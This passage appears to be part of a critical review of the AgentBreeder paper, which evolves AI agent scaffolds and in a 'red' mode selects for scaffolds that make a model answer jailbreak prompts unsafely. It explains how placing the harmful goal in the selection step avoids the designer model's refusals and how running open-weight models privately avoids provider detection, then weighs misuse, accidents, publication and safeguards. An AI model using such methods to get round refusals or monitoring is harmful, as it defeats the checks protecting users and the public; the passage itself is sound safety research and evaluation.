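The red run shows a larger gap in this protection. Its designer model received only requests for more capable scaffolds, so it had nothing to refuse. The harmful objective was in the selection step, which the designer model does not perform. A model that refuses every openly harmful request would probably still have taken part.

However, hiding the objective from the designer model also prevents the model from working towards it, so harmful designs have to appear by chance. Ten generations produced little or nothing beyond the seeds. An attacker can state the goal openly and risk refusal, or conceal it and rely on selection alone, which looks slow from this one run.

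The provider of the base model may also notice the search, because testing about 100 new designs on 100 prompts each means some 10,000 attempts to get known kinds of harmful answers, many involving several model calls. An attacker could avoid this by running an open-weight base model privately. But anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which would leave much less need for a scaffold that gets around its refusals.

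The premise that the search gives an attacker something new matters most and has the least support. With the plainest scaffold in the set, GPT-4o mini already answered 76.8% of the prompts unsafely. The prompts were jailbreaks from a public dataset, so an attacker who wanted harmful text from this model needed only the dataset. The search added at most 4.8 percentage points to the unsafe rate.

The gain was small partly because the base model was so weak. If a stronger model gave unsafe answers to 5% of the same prompts, a scaffold that raised this to 40% would be a real gain for an attacker. The red run gives no evidence on whether a search could find such a scaffold, and there is little evidence elsewhere. Gringras found large shifts in recent models, but on a test of sycophancy rather than compliance with harmful requests. The evolved programming workflow that Shao and colleagues studied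 did raise compliance with requests for malicious code, but its base model had refused only about a third of them.

The results could also differ for agents that use tools. In AgentBreeder, a scaffold can only make the model more willing to write something. A scaffold that controls a browser or a payment account lets the model do things it could not do by writing text, so a better scaffold might make a harmful agent more competent as well as more compliant. The red run did not test such agents.

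The evidence so far shows that a harmful search is easy to set up, but not that the scaffolds it produces would be much use to an attacker. An experiment that started from a base model with strong refusals would be a far better test of the danger than repeating the red run with GPT-4o mini. For the same reason, its results would need more careful handling.

### Deliberate misuse and accidents

A malicious user and a careless developer might run nearly the same search, but the evidence has different implications for each. The added risk from misuse depends on how the search compares with the attacker's other options, which were nearly as good in the red run.

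The risk of an accident depends on how unsafe the deployed scaffold is compared with the one the developer would otherwise have used, and on whether anybody notices. The attacker's other options are irrelevant here. In the red table, two scaffolds that read equally well differ by almost 48 points in harm. A developer could pick the worse one without malice and without running a search.

Accidental problems are also likely to be shorter-lived than deliberate misuse, because a developer who made a mistake will usually want to fix it. An ordinary safety test before release can therefore prevent most of the damage from accidents, but it would not stop an attacker, who would use it to pick the most harmful design. However, accidents can affect more people, because a company may deploy one scaffold to all its customers.

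Rosser and Foerster use one experiment to address both accidents and misuse. It supports their concern about accidents better than it supports a concern about misuse. The evidence about accidents comes from the spread of scores across scaffolds, and the search rewarded for unsafe behaviour adds very little to it.

### The case for publishing

Rosser and Foerster say they released the work so that developers can test for safety problems before deployment. They suggest that AI companies could run a red search on each new model as part of the release process, to find scaffolds in which the model becomes unsafe. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that others could misuse the method to develop harmful scaffolds. They say they believe the defensive benefits outweigh the risks, but they don't estimate either.

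The proposal is broadly sensible, since a model that is safe on its own may not be safe in every scaffold. As a first step, a company could run its model through a varied set of hand-written scaffolds and report the worst result. This would cost less than a search and, in this experiment, would have found nearly the same level of harm. A red search becomes worthwhile if it reliably finds weaknesses that the hand-written set misses. This experiment doesn't show that it can, because the search was run only once and the gain was within the margin of error. If a red search of a new model found nothing, the company would know only that a limited number of attempts had failed.

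A useful test should also explain what made a scaffold unsafe, so that developers can avoid it. The paper prints the code of only one evolved scaffold, the panel of science experts, and omits the code of the most harmful design. This omission is cautious, but it means readers cannot learn from that design.

Nöther and colleagues give a different reason for publishing their automated adversary, which is that they consider the risk minimal because the adversary overwrites an agent's instructions directly, and few real attackers could do that. This is a fair point about their own set-up but less reassuring about the method, because the same kind of search can work with weaker access. Wang and colleagues' attack search, for example, changes only the text an agent reads.

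Rosser and Foerster gave a talk on AgentBreeder at an ICLR workshop before publishing it in the main track of NeurIPS. In the NeurIPS abstract, they still report "adversarially weak scaffolds emerging concurrently with capability optimization". This is literally true, but they don't mention in the abstract that the hand-written scaffolds were about as weak.

### Safeguards

In its paper checklist, NeurIPS asks authors whether they have put safeguards in place for releases with a high risk of misuse. Rosser and Foerster answer yes, citing a non-commercial licence for the code and their discussion of dual use. Elsewhere in the checklist, they state that the code has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use, so the terms are unclear. Neither licence would do much to stop misuse, since even the non-commercial one permits many harmful uses that make no money, and people who plan to break the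 law are unlikely to be put off by a licence.

The guidance printed with the checklist mentions stronger measures, including access restrictions, safety filters and monitoring for misuse. Restricting access to the red mode alone would achieve little, because anyone with the blue code could reverse the score. Restricting the whole program would not achieve much more, because Hu and colleagues had already described the basic loop in 2024. Authors can more usefully withhold what a search produces, such as harmful scaffolds that work on current models or attacks that developers have not yet had a chance to defend against, because these take money and effort to find again.

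Accidents are easier to protect against, and much of that protection can be built into the search. Before starting, a developer can score a scaffold that refuses every request. If it comes last on the measure meant to represent safety, the measure has the wrong sign. A reward that penalises refusals is harder to catch this way, because a scaffold that refuses everything should score badly on helpfulness. To catch that mistake, the developer needs a separate set of harmful requests whose results don't affect the reward, and someone to read a sample of the answers.

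Including an adversary in the search, as MaMa does, is another safeguard of this kind because it can expose a weakness before release. It protects only developers who choose to use it, and only if the search's score penalises unsafe behaviour.

For the longer term, Rosser and Foerster propose tracing the interactions inside a scaffold as well as testing its final answers. They also call for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The requirements would depend on how much of the scaffold an assessor can inspect. A safety case for an evolved scaffold would need to state what the search rewarded, because a reader may be unable to tell from the finished code alone whether selection favoured safe or unsafe answers.
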